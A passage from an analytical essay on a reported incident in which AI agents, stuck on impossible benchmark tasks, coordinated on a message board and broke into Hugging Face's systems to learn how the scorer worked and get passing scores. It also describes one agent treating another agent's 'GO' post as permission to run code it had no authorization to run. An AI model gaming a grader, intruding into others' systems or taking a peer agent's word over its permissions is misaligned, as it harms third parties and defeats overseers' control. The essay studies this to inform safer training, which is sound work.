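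Much of this happened because the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among them. OpenAI adds in its technical report that an agent was more likely to take part the longer it was allowed to reason.

Many agents worked out that their task was impossible. By Bratman's standards, they should have dropped the intention to solve it, and in a sense they did. But they still wanted a passing score and looked for another way to get it. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive for the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents wanted access and information because these seemed useful for something else, much as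 *P₂B* predicts.

Their behavior is harder to explain with one fixed utility function. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, in order to give the others information. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for the group. OpenAI describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", because agents disrupted one another's work and disagreed about tactics. A few read the message board, decided that the activity was wrong and refused to join.

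Shah's construction guarantees that some utility function fits all this. A more serious suggestion is that every agent wanted as many of them as possible to pass, which would explain the sacrifices but not the refusals. It also does not explain why, in OpenAI's tests after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. An agent whose goals depend that much on its instructions may pursue a definite goal in each setting, but knowing what it does in one setting tells people little about what it will do in the next.

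Expected-utility reasoning does appear inside the agents' plans, though both a planner and a maximizer could reason this way. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that had set up an experiment on the scorer and was about to submit its work. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result, so it cancelled it.

So the behaviour doesn't require a fixed utility function. Persistence, skill and ordinary reasoning about how to achieve a goal seem to be enough. The evidence is mostly the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI did, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the model's training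 runs, in which such attempts sometimes earned reward.

The incident also weakens the hope that an agent with modest goals will use only modest means. These agents broke into another company's systems to try to pass a test, which is a modest and temporary goal, and nothing suggests that they had any view about how the world should be.

The agents persisted more reliably than they held back. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. A planner firmly committed to staying within its permissions would have needed a better reason to reconsider.

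OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken. Such a grader can give different marks to two agents that leave the world in the same state. If the training works, it will produce agents that care, or act as if they care, about histories. Shah argued that no theorem rules out a capable agent of this kind, but only further tests can show whether one would keep acting this way on a task as frustrating as those in July.
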